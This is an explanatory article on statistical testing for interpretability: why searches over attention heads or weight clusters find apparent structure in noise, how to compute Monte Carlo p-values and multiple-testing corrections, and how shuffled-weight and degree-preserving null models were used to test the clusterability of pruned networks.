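# Statistical significance and null models for components found by search inside neural networks

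## Why a search can return a convincing component from noise

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the work is search. A researcher scores many parts of the network, or many groups of parts, and reports the ones with the highest scores. The highest of many scores is high even when every score is noise, so before claiming that a group of parts forms a unit, the researcher needs to know how high a score the same search returns when there is no unit to find.

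Brain imaging researchers encountered the same problem earlier. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the standard analysis of the time still found voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. Many of the remedies for this problem come from brain imaging and genetics, where researchers routinely run tens of thousands of tests at once.

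### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it produces a number, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a more probable token.

At each position the network holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks that add to the stream. The attention block has several attention heads that run in parallel. A head moves information between positions. It computes a vector from each token up to the current one, takes a weighted average of those vectors, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current token. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron)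 block handles each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

*From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes the update of one layer as a sum:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Here $r_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ out of $H$ heads in that layer, and $m_l$ is the contribution of the MLP block. Heads are convenient to search over because their contributions are added together, so a researcher can delete one term and let the rest of the network run. However, the heads are not statistically independent, because a head in layer 9 takes its input from a stream that earlier heads have already changed, and all their weights come from a single training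 run.

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with the prompt. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use often. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in total.

### Components, circuits and ablation

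A component is any part of a network that a search can return: a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a learned feature (a pattern of activation that a second network extracts), or a group of these. A subnetwork is a subset of the network's parts together with the connections among them. Researchers call a subnetwork a circuit when they claim that it carries out a particular task or behaviour.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) define these terms formally in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They represent the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges carry the output of one node to the input of another. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the input to the output, and its complement contains all the other edges.

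Researchers study what a component does by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. The simplest method sets the contribution to zero. Another replaces it with a value from a related prompt. Shi and colleagues illustrate the second method with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which a competent model should continue with a number above 73. The related prompt has 1901 in place of 1973, so it is just as grammatical, but nearly any ending fits. The researcher runs the related prompt, stores its activations and feeds them into the run on the original prompt at every edge outside the circuit.

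A circuit's faithfulness is how closely its output, when it runs alone, matches the full network's output. Shi and colleagues measure this as a distance, so a lower number means a more faithful circuit, while other researchers report the circuit's performance as a percentage of the full network's, where higher is better.

### The four ingredients of a search

Any search for a component has a family of candidates, a score, an optimiser and data. The family is everything the search could have returned. The score is the number the search tries to maximise, such as the drop in accuracy after ablation. The optimiser is the procedure that looks for a high score, such as an exhaustive check or a greedy algorithm that adds one part at a time. The data are the inputs on which the researcher computes the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an interpretability task in similar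 terms, by the questions an explanation must answer, the admissible explanations and the measure of error. The list here includes the optimiser because a stronger one finds higher scores in noise as well as in real structure.

Researchers easily underestimate how large a family of candidates their search covers. Someone who ranks 144 heads by their individual effects and keeps the top five has made only 144 measurements, but has selected the set with the highest average individual effect from all 481,008,528 possible five-head sets, because sorting is a fast way to optimise over that family.

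Which components a search finds also depends on the score and the data. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) looked for the 100 attention heads most involved in processing images in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. Two random halves of the same data agreed on 96 to 99 of the 100 heads. The median overlap fell to 84 with a different set of images, and to 49 when the score counted the attention of different tokens. The near-perfect agreement between halves therefore shows only that the ranking is stable for one score on one kind of data. A researcher who tried several scores before choosing one has also searched a larger family of candidates than the final method alone would include.

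### Null hypotheses and p-values

The null hypothesis is that the claimed structure is absent. To test it, a researcher needs a null model, which is a way of generating networks, data or components that lack the structure but keep other stated properties. The researcher then compares the real component's score with the scores from the null model. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

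Different null models test different things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, including random weights throughout the network, new random weights in one block only, partly trained versions of the same network, and shuffled labels. A random control takes less compute. The researcher compares the candidate with a component drawn at random from the same network, without any search, and matched to the candidate in size or position.

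A permutation test compares a result with those obtained after shuffling the labels. Suppose a neuron seems to respond more strongly to positive film reviews than to negative ones. The researcher computes the difference between the two average responses, then shuffles the "positive" and "negative" labels at random many times, recomputing the difference each time. If the labels are unrelated to the neuron's responses, the original difference should look like one of the shuffled differences.

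The argument depends on exchangeability. Items are exchangeable if, under the null hypothesis, swapping their labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, give an example from brain imaging where this condition fails. A researcher wants to test for a difference between the sexes, but age also affects the measurements. Even if sex has no effect, a young subject and an old one are not interchangeable, so shuffling the labels freely gives the wrong null distribution. The same problem can arise when shuffling labels across a network's heads if early and late layers differ for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested.

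Trying every possible shuffle is rarely practical, so researchers draw a random sample of null results. With $B$ null draws, of which $b$ score at least as high as the real component, the Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

Many published analyses leave out the ones added to the numerator and denominator, but the test needs them to keep its intended error rate. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed score is one more draw from the null distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking. The chance that at most $b$ null scores exceed it is therefore $(b+1)/(B+1)$. The fraction $b/B$ is an unbiased estimate of the ideal p-value, but using it in the test produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, Phipson and Smyth's formula gives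 a false positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended rate.

A permutation p-value is sometimes computed as the fraction of permutations whose result is at least as extreme as the observed one. This causes more errors when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give an example with 30,000 genes, none of which has a real effect, and 1,000 permutations for each. About 30 of the genes will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero times any number is still zero.

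*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact. It also describes an equivalent method, which is to include the unshuffled data among the shuffles and take the proportion that reach the observed score. Winkler and colleagues count this way, so they give the smallest possible p-value as 1 over the number of shuffles. If $B$ counts only the null draws, the minimum is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. The test is valid for any number of draws, and adding more only lowers the minimum. A p-value at the minimum means that no null draw reached the observed score, but it doesn't show by how much the score beat them, so the effect size must be reported too.

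### Two corrections for searching many candidates

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for $m$ tests at an overall level $\alpha$, each candidate needs a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$. This works because the chance that at least one of $m$ events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Shi and colleagues use it when they test the edges of a circuit one after another.

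For 144 heads and an overall level of 0.05, the threshold is 0.00035. By the formula above, a Monte Carlo p-value needs at least 2,879 null draws to get that low. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* compares its top-100 sets with random sets of heads under twelve search settings, and reports an adjusted p-value of 0.048 from a comparison with 250 random sets matched by layer. It uses Holm's adjustment, a refinement of Bonferroni that multiplies the smallest of $m$ p-values by $m$. The smallest p-value that 250 draws allow is 1/251, and twelve times that is also 0.048, so the reported result is probably the lowest possible. With 20 draws, the lowest possible adjusted value would have been 12/21, or 0.57, so even a very large effect could not have been significant.

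The Bonferroni correction makes no assumption about how the tests depend on one another, but it loses power when the candidates overlap. Two five-head sets that share four heads are nearly the same candidate, yet the correction counts them as two tests.

The maximum-statistic method avoids the counting. The researcher runs the search on the real data and keeps the best score. Then they generate a null draw, run the same search on it from start to finish and keep its best score, and repeat this $B$ times. The Monte Carlo p-value compares the real best score with the null best scores. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* gives the version due to Westfall and Young, in which the adjusted p-value of candidate $i$, with observed statistic $t_i$, is

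$$\tilde p_i = \Pr\left(\max_{1\le l\le m} |T_l| \ge |t_i| \;\middle|\; H_M\right)$$

where $H_M$ is the complete null hypothesis that none of the $m$ candidates has a real effect.

Using the null distribution of the maximum to set the threshold corrects for the whole family of candidates. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains that this works because at least one false positive occurs exactly when the maximum passes the threshold. If the null maximum passes it in only 5% of draws, the chance of any false positive is 5%, however many candidates there are and however much they overlap. The same paper shuffles whole images rather than single points, so that neighbouring points stay as correlated in the null draws as in the real data. It also repeats its image-processing step on every shuffled image, which makes the step part of the test statistic. A search algorithm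 should likewise be rerun in full on every null draw, which produces a repeated-search null.

The scores should all have the same null distribution, a condition Winkler and colleagues give for statistics across an image. If one head's measurements are ten times as noisy as the rest, that head will supply the maximum in most null draws, and a real effect in a quieter head will not stand out. Dividing each effect by its standard error usually fixes this.

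### An example with 144 heads and no effects

The numbers in this example are calculated and don't come from a real network. Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn and measures the effect on some task, but no head has any true effect. The measured effects are then pure noise from the limited sample of prompts. Assume they are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

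The researcher keeps the five heads with the largest effects. On average, the five largest of 144 such draws are about 2.63, 2.28, 2.09, 1.96 and 1.85, with a mean of about 2.16. Five heads drawn at random have an expected mean of 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. The chosen five therefore appear to lie about 4.8 standard deviations above chance. If the five heads had been picked at random, the probability of a mean this high would be less than one in a million.

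Comparing the chosen five heads with random sets scored on the same measurements makes the problem worse. The chosen five have the highest mean of all 481 million sets, so a random set can match them only if it contains the same five heads. Whether the researcher draws 100 random sets or 1,000, the p-value will almost certainly be the smallest that number of draws allows, whatever the data.

If the selection is repeated on fresh noise, the five best heads will usually be different, but their mean will again be about 2.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 across repetitions. The original result is therefore ordinary under this repeated-search null. To be significant at the 5% level, the mean of the top five would have to reach roughly 2.6, whereas the naive comparison with one random set requires only 0.74. A Bonferroni correction over all 481 million sets would require about 2.8, which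 is somewhat more than necessary because the sets overlap so heavily.

Shuffling the names of the heads can't show whether the highest-scoring set of five heads could have arisen by chance. Any five heads are a candidate under any naming, so the five largest values still give the highest total, every shuffle returns the observed score, and the p-value is always 1. In *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies*, which studies searches for the set with the highest total score, Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues (2015) warn that calibration by permutation makes sense only if shuffling changes the family of candidates. Shuffling works for a family with some structure, such as runs of adjacent layers. For unstructured sets, the null draws need another source, such as shuffled labels on the prompts.

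A simpler check is to measure the five chosen heads again on independent data, where their mean falls to about 0, give or take 0.45. The difference between 2.2 and 0 is the selection effect, the inflation of a component's measured effect that comes from choosing it because that measurement was large.

The selection effect also exaggerates real findings. Suppose the heads have true effects that vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is as large as before. The top five will then have a measured mean of about 3.1, of which only half is real (again a calculation). A new measurement of the same heads would give about 1.5, so the first report would overstate the size of a real component by a factor of two.

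Neuroscientists use the terms "circular analysis" and "double dipping" for selecting and testing on the same data. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which neurons show no overall change in activity after a manipulation. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, and the quiet ones appear to have become more active and the active ones less active. A neuron that happened to measure low the first time will tend to measure higher the second time, with or without the manipulation.

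The solution is to choose a component on one set of inputs and measure its effect on held-out data, meaning inputs that played no part in the choice. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) screens attention heads on one set of prompts, ranks them on another, and freezes the selection before measuring the effect on prompts with different names and sentence templates.

### Four questions for every case

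The number of candidates in a search includes every component the search could have returned, along with the scores, group sizes and datasets that the researcher tried and dropped. It is often far larger than the number of measurements.

A null model that discards too much of the network's structure is easy to beat. For example, if late layers have larger effects than early ones, any set of late heads will beat random heads drawn from the whole network, and the result reflects depth alone. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the set being tested removes that explanation. Held-out data control only for noise from the sample of inputs. A head in a network with random weights can have a perfectly repeatable effect on new prompts even though it has learned nothing.

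A sum of positive effects grows with each member added to the group. Arias-Castro and colleagues divide the sum by the square root of the group's size, which gives any fixed group of noise values the same spread. After a search, however, the corrected score can still depend on size. In the 144-head example, the best five heads score about 4.8 and the best twenty about 7.1, because there are so many more ways to pick twenty. If the real search allowed the group size to vary, the null search must allow it too.

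Pseudoreplication means treating dependent observations as independent in an analysis. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In a study of neural networks, the independent unit might be a prompt, a head or a whole training run, depending on the claim. Independent prompts can support a claim about what five heads do in one network. For a claim about networks of that kind, the unit is the trained network, so one network gives a sample size of one, even if it has 144 heads.

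## Clusters and dense groups in the weight graph, tested against shuffled weights

A network's weights stay fixed after training, so a researcher can search them for groups of neurons without choosing any prompts or images. The idea, which comes from network science, is that neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest may form a unit. Every network, even one that has learned nothing, contains groups that look somewhat like this.

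### From weights to a graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, mainly studied networks made only of MLP layers. They treated each neuron, input pixel and output logit as a node in a graph. Edges joined nodes in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight was the absolute value of the network weight between them, so a strongly negative connection counted as much as a strongly positive one. They left out biases (constants that neurons add to their sums) and any neuron that had lost all its connections. A network with 28 × 28 pixel input images, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs becomes a graph with 1,818 nodes and 399,872 possible edges.

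A node's degree is the number of its edges, and its strength is the sum of their weights.

### How large a clique chance produces

A clique is a group of nodes in which every pair has an edge. Suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes and each pair has an edge with probability 1/2, independently of the other pairs. A given set of 15 nodes has 105 pairs, so it forms a clique with probability $2^{-105}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{-32}$. Taken alone, that would be overwhelming evidence of structure. But the graph has about $6.9 \times 10^{32}$ sets of 15 nodes. The expected number of cliques with $k$ nodes is

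$$E_k = \binom{1000}{k}\, 2^{-k(k-1)/2}$$

which is about 4,200 for 14 nodes, 17 for 15 nodes and 0.03 for 16 nodes.

Given the variance of the count, at least 84% of these random graphs contain a 15-node clique, so the average of 17 does not come from a few graphs with a huge number of cliques and many with none. An exhaustive search that returns a 15-node clique has therefore found what it would usually find in noise. A 16-node clique would be significant at the 5% level, because the chance of at least one is no higher than the expected number of such cliques.

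The size of the clique found also depends on the optimiser. A greedy search that keeps adding any node connected to all the current members loses about half of its remaining candidates at each step, so on this random graph it usually stops at around ten nodes. A 15-node clique from a greedy search on a real network would be surprising, even though most such random graphs contain a clique of that size.

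The cutoff between 15 and 16 nodes also depends on the null model. With an edge probability of 0.6, the expected number of 16-node cliques is about 100 million. Uneven degrees also raise the count. If each node has a number, 0.9 for 100 of the nodes and 0.7 for the other 900, and two nodes connect with a probability equal to the product of their numbers, about 52% of pairs have an edge. A uniform random graph of that density has two or three 16-node cliques on average, but here the 100 well-connected nodes alone have about 14 million, without any special affinity between the members of a clique.

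In the graph of an MLP, no clique can have more than two nodes, because three neurons can't all be in layers adjacent to one another. The nearest equivalent is a complete block, in which every neuron in a group in one layer connects to every neuron in a group in the next. Many of the networks in this section were pruned, which sets the smallest weights to zero. If pruning left a random 10% of the connections between two layers of 256 neurons, there would be on average about 7,600 complete three-by-three blocks and about 3 complete four-by-four blocks. A complete five-by-five block would be very unlikely, with an expected number of about 0.000008.

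### Scores for density

Most real groups are not complete, so a search needs a score for how dense a group is. Edge density is the fraction of pairs in the group that have an edge. Any two connected nodes have the maximum density of 1, so the score favours tiny groups, and a search without a minimum group size can return a single edge.

Average degree, counting only edges inside the group, favours very large groups. In the 1,000-node random graph, the whole graph scores about 500, while a 15-node clique scores 14. Even a 50-node clique, which would almost never arise by chance, scores only 49.

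Subtracting the number of edges expected by chance helps with both problems. The 50-node clique has 1,225 edges, compared with 612.5 expected by chance, an excess of 35 standard deviations. In a random graph, there is less than a 2% chance that any group of 50 nodes has an excess above 20 standard deviations. However, the largest excess a search can find in noise still grows with group size. This size bias also affects summed node scores.

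Brain researchers often use modularity, which makes a similar subtraction for a whole division of the graph into groups. Soto, Bassett and Ashby (2014), in *Dissociable changes in functional network topology underlie early category learning*, define it as

$$Q = \sum_{g}\,\sum_{i,j \in g}\left(W_{ij} - \frac{S_i S_j}{T}\right)$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight between nodes $i$ and $j$, $S_i$ is the strength of node $i$, and $T$ is the sum of all the nodes' strengths. The inner sum covers the pairs of nodes within one group $g$, and the outer sum adds up the groups. The second term in the brackets is the weight expected between two nodes of those strengths. Two strong nodes therefore get no credit merely for having a strong connection.

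This correction applies to each pair of nodes and doesn't account for the search over partitions, so the best partition of a random graph still has a positive $Q$. The expected weight also has to change for a layered network, because the formula gives some expected weight between neurons in the same layer, where no connection can exist. Many different partitions can also have nearly the same $Q$, so a high $Q$ can support the claim that a network has groups without showing which neurons belong to which group. Soto and colleagues ran the optimisation 100 times on each brain network and combined the results into a consensus partition.

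### The normalised cut

Filan and colleagues' score, the normalised cut or n-cut, also applies to a division of the whole graph. For $k$ clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$ it is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the strengths of its nodes. A low n-cut means well-separated clusters. Dividing it by $k$ gives the average share of a cluster's weight that crosses its boundary. The division by volume penalises very small clusters, since a single neuron has all of its weight outside its own cluster.

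Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is intractable for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. The algorithm computes the matrix $D^{-1}(D-A)$, where $A$ holds the edge weights and $D$ has the nodes' strengths on its diagonal. It takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses their entries as $k$ coordinates for each neuron. Neurons with strong connections tend to get similar coordinates. The k-means algorithm then groups nearby points into clusters.

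Assigning neurons to four equal clusters at random would give an n-cut of about 3, because three quarters of the weight would connect neurons in different clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, a 2020 forerunner of the study, applied spectral clustering to 200 networks with untrained random weights and found n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. The search alone accounts for this drop from about 3.

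### Trained networks compared with their own shuffles

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) tested small image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects, here shrunk and converted to greyscale). Each condition had ten networks. Pruning removed 90% of the weights. Half of the networks were trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one neuron.

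For each trained network, the researchers randomly shuffled the entries of every weight matrix, clustered the shuffled network into four groups and recorded its n-cut, repeating this 320 times. This is a repeated-search null because they reran the whole clustering on every shuffle, so spectral clustering's ability to find groups in noise can't explain a significant result. A network with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles has a Monte Carlo p-value of 1/321, or about 0.003.

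The table gives the results. Its last column uses a second null model that shuffles only the non-zero weights, which keeps the pattern of surviving connections.

| Dataset | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Beat every full shuffle | Beat every non-zero shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.840 | 2.039 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
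| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.880 | 1.992 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.726 | 2.013 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.001 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.840 | 1.997 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

If trained networks were no different from their shuffled versions, an average of 0.03 networks out of ten would beat all 320 shuffles, so chance can't explain seven or ten. The ten networks in each condition come from separate training runs, so the results support a claim about that kind of network, not just one network.

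The effects are small, however. In the Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout, about 47% of a cluster's weight crosses its boundary, compared with 50% after shuffling. With dropout, the figures are 43% and 50%. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

All ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than all of their own shuffles before pruning, and five still were after pruning. These networks differ from the null model as clearly as the Fashion-MNIST networks do, but in the opposite direction. Something other than clusters must therefore be able to make a trained network differ from its shuffles.

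The result also depends on the number of clusters. With seven or ten clusters, all ten MNIST networks without dropout had a lower n-cut than every shuffle. With two clusters, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network did, but nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks did, with or without dropout. The failures may occur because the best two-way split divides the network by depth. Shuffling within layers leaves the total weight between each pair of layers unchanged, so it can't change the n-cut of such a split. If the average absolute weight were the same in every layer, separating the pixels and first hidden layer from everything else would give an n-cut of 0.34, close to the observed values of 0.29 to 0.33.

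### Does clustering come from learning?

Pruning lowers the n-cut even in networks that have learned nothing. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels, which they failed to learn. Without dropout, their mean n-cut fell from 2.338 to 2.093 after pruning. The shuffled networks averaged 2.081, and none of the ten trained networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. If the pruned networks had been compared with unpruned random weights instead, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of training.

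In another experiment, the researchers reduced the random dataset to 3,000 images, which networks without dropout could memorise. All ten of these networks were more clusterable than every shuffled version of their weights. Networks with dropout mostly failed to memorise the labels, and only three of ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Clusterability therefore seems to accompany learning even when there is nothing meaningful to learn, which makes it doubtful that the clusters correspond to meaningful parts of a task.

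A third experiment used ten networks without dropout and ten with dropout, all trained on the larger random dataset for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). One network without dropout and three with dropout beat every shuffle, although none had learned the labels. When Filan and colleagues repeated this experiment with 12 clusters and 50 shuffles, no network beat every shuffle.

### The 2021 results

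The 2021 study used 12 clusters and five networks per condition. It used 50 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/51, or about 0.02. MLPs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with dropout or with no regularisation, were more strongly clustered than all 50 shuffles in every run, before and after pruning.

With L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, no MLP on either dataset beat all its shuffles. The pruned MNIST networks had a mean n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. Small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, never beat all their shuffles after pruning. On CIFAR-10, all five pruned networks of the larger VGG type beat all their shuffles when trained with dropout, but none did without regularisation.

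Filan and colleagues also tested six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. Five had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with the 100 shuffles used, and the sixth had a p-value of 0.02. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, compared with 4.185 for its shuffles. This gap is dozens of standard deviations because the shuffles varied so little, but the share of weight that crosses between clusters differs by only half a percentage point. About a third of the clusters' weight still leads outside them, which matters to a researcher who wants to study the clusters separately.

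### Removing a cluster

A cluster in the weights may have no identifiable function. To check, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* divided one Fashion-MNIST network into ten clusters and ablated the part of each cluster in a single hidden layer. As controls, the researchers ablated 100 random sets of the same number of neurons in that layer.

For 14 of the 24 parts tested, removing the part reduced accuracy more than removing any of its 100 random controls. Nine of those 14 each made up at least 5% of their layer and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point when removed. The largest drop, 18.7 percentage points, came from removing a group containing about a quarter of the first hidden layer. Removing random sets of the same size reduced accuracy by 0.4 points on average.

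The researchers chose the clusters from the weights and tested them on accuracy, so selection and testing used different measurements. But the random controls match the clusters only in size and layer. If a cluster contains stronger neurons than average, removing it would do more damage whether or not the neurons work together. Matching the random sets for neuron strength as well would separate the two explanations.

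### What the full shuffle removes

Shuffling a weight matrix keeps all of its values, including the zeros and the few very large weights, but changes which neurons have them. In a trained network, some neurons have much larger weights than others, and some have weights that are nearly all close to zero. After a full shuffle, every neuron in a layer has roughly the same strength, meaning the total size of its weights. A significant result can therefore come from uneven strengths in the trained network, even if no group of neurons is more strongly connected than those strengths would predict.

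Suppose a network has three layers, with the same total weight entering and leaving the middle one. Half of the middle neurons receive three quarters of the incoming weight but send out only a quarter of the outgoing weight, and the other half do the reverse. The weights are otherwise even. Grouping the first half with the layer below and the second half with the layer above gives an n-cut of 0.5. If every connection had the same weight, no two-way split could score below 1. The uneven network would easily score better than its shuffled versions, and one of its "clusters" would be the layer below plus the neurons that receive a lot and pass on little.

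Dead neurons can push the result the other way. If training silences many neurons, the remaining weights concentrate on the few left, which are then densely connected to one another. Shuffling scatters those weights across the whole layer, leaving many neurons with only one or two strong connections. The graph then almost breaks into small pieces, which spectral clustering can separate by cutting little edge weight. This probably explains why the L1 networks scored so much worse than their shuffles.

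A few trained networks with L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of the weights, also had small groups of neurons with almost no connection to the rest, which put their n-cuts near zero. Filan and colleagues thought these low values did not reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. A rule like this needs to apply to the shuffles too, because otherwise the null distribution keeps the kind of extreme result that the researchers have removed from the real data.

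The non-zero shuffle in the last column of the table is a partial remedy. It keeps the exact pattern of connections, and therefore each neuron's degree, and moves only the sizes of the surviving weights. For Fashion-MNIST without dropout, the number of networks that beat every shuffle drops from ten to none, so the pattern left by pruning accounts for much of the original result. Learning shaped this pattern, so it may contain real clusters, but it may also just reflect that some neurons kept many connections and others few. The non-zero shuffle can't distinguish these possibilities because it holds the pattern fixed.

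The p-values that *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* lists for individual networks all equal $(1 + 10m)/321$ for some whole number $m$. This is odd, because with 320 separate shuffles, the number that match or beat the real network should not always be a multiple of ten. Most likely, the researchers drew 32 shuffles and the calculation counted each one ten times. If so, the smallest possible p-value in these lists is 1/33, or about 0.03, and the six Fashion-MNIST networks listed at 0.034 against the non-zero shuffle should have 2/33, or about 0.06. The study's main results come from different draws, so the problem may not affect them.

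### Keeping each neuron's degree and strength

Researchers who study brain networks have worked on this problem for longer. *Influence of Neighborhood SES on Functional Brain Network Development* (2018) compared each participant's brain network with 100 draws from each of two null models. The first keeps the degree distribution, and the second is stricter because it also keeps the strength distribution.

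The usual way to shuffle a graph while keeping each node's degree (its number of connections) is to swap the ends of two edges. If $a$ connects to $b$ and $c$ connects to $d$, the swap connects $a$ to $d$ and $c$ to $b$, as long as those edges don't already exist. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) applies this to a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in a nervous system, and aims for ten times as many swaps as there are edges. Each weight stays with its sending neuron, so a neuron's total outgoing weight doesn't change, but its total incoming weight can.

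Keeping both totals is harder. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) introduced a method that randomises the connections, then assigns the original weights to them in a way that roughly preserves each node's strength. The correlation between original and randomised strengths was above 0.9 for networks of at least 100 nodes, and above 0.95 for those of at least 250.

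*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) assigns the weights by simulated annealing. Its algorithm looks for the arrangement that minimises

$$E = \sum_i \left(s_i^{\text{null}} - s_i^{\text{real}}\right)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of node $i$. In general, simulated annealing proposes small changes, accepts those that reduce the error, and also accepts some that increase it, less and less often as it goes on. On graphs of 83 nodes, each null network took about 0.3 seconds, and its strengths had a correlation of at least 0.9958 with the real ones.

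A trained MLP would need a version that respects its layers. One possible procedure is as follows.

1. Take each weight matrix separately, so that connections stay between the same two layers.
2. Swap the ends of randomly chosen pairs of non-zero connections, with about ten times as many swaps as connections. This keeps the number of connections into and out of every neuron.
3. Reassign the original absolute weights to the new connections by simulated annealing, with an error that adds up the mismatches in incoming strength and in outgoing strength.
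4. Measure how closely the strengths match, and run the annealing for longer if the match is poor.
5. Run spectral clustering on the result with the same number of clusters and the same settings as for the trained network, and record the n-cut.
6. Repeat all of this a few hundred times and compute the Monte Carlo p-value.

The third step treats incoming and outgoing strength separately because a null model that kept only their total would not account for an imbalance between them. In the three-layer example, every middle neuron has the same total strength, and only the balance between incoming and outgoing weight is uneven.

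The second step does nothing in an unpruned network, where every possible connection between adjacent layers already exists, so the weights themselves have to change. For two neurons in one layer and two in the next, adding a small amount to two of the four connections and subtracting it from the other two can leave all four strengths unchanged. *Constrained randomisation of weighted networks* (Ansmann and Lehnertz, 2012) presents a method for generating random networks with given strengths through a long chain of small changes. These networks no longer have the original set of weights, so a researcher may want to compare the result with a null that keeps the weights and lets the strengths vary, as Ansmann and Lehnertz did for brain and trade networks.

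### Checking the null model itself

A null model doesn't always preserve the properties it is meant to preserve. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* also tested a simpler method that matches weights to connections by rank, which recent studies had adopted as a strict control. In adult brain networks, the node strengths it produced had a correlation of only 0.88 with the real ones, compared with 0.9998 for annealing. It also artificially increased the coupling between a connection's weight and the strengths of its nodes, which was 0.987 in the null networks and 0.437 in the real ones. A real brain network could therefore beat this null only because it lacks the artificially strong coupling.

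Some shuffles cannot change a clustering score. In *The information content of brain states is explained by structural constraints*, Weninger, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) randomised brain networks by applying the same random permutation to the rows and columns of the connection matrix. This keeps all degrees, weights and strengths, and changes only which brain region has which place in the network. That can be informative for their question, the energy needed to reach particular patterns of brain activity, because those patterns belong to particular regions. It would be useless for testing a clustering score, because the graph is the same apart from its labels and the p-value would always be 1, as with shuffling the names of attention heads.

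A shuffle can also change a property that nobody meant to test. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, used the 297-neuron connectome of the worm *C. elegans* as a fixed recurrent network. Its neurons for the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, form a group with no connections to the rest. Degree-preserving swaps joined this group to the main network, which Churchland and colleagues note may have contributed to the changes they measured. The same could happen to the small separate groups in Filan and colleagues' networks.

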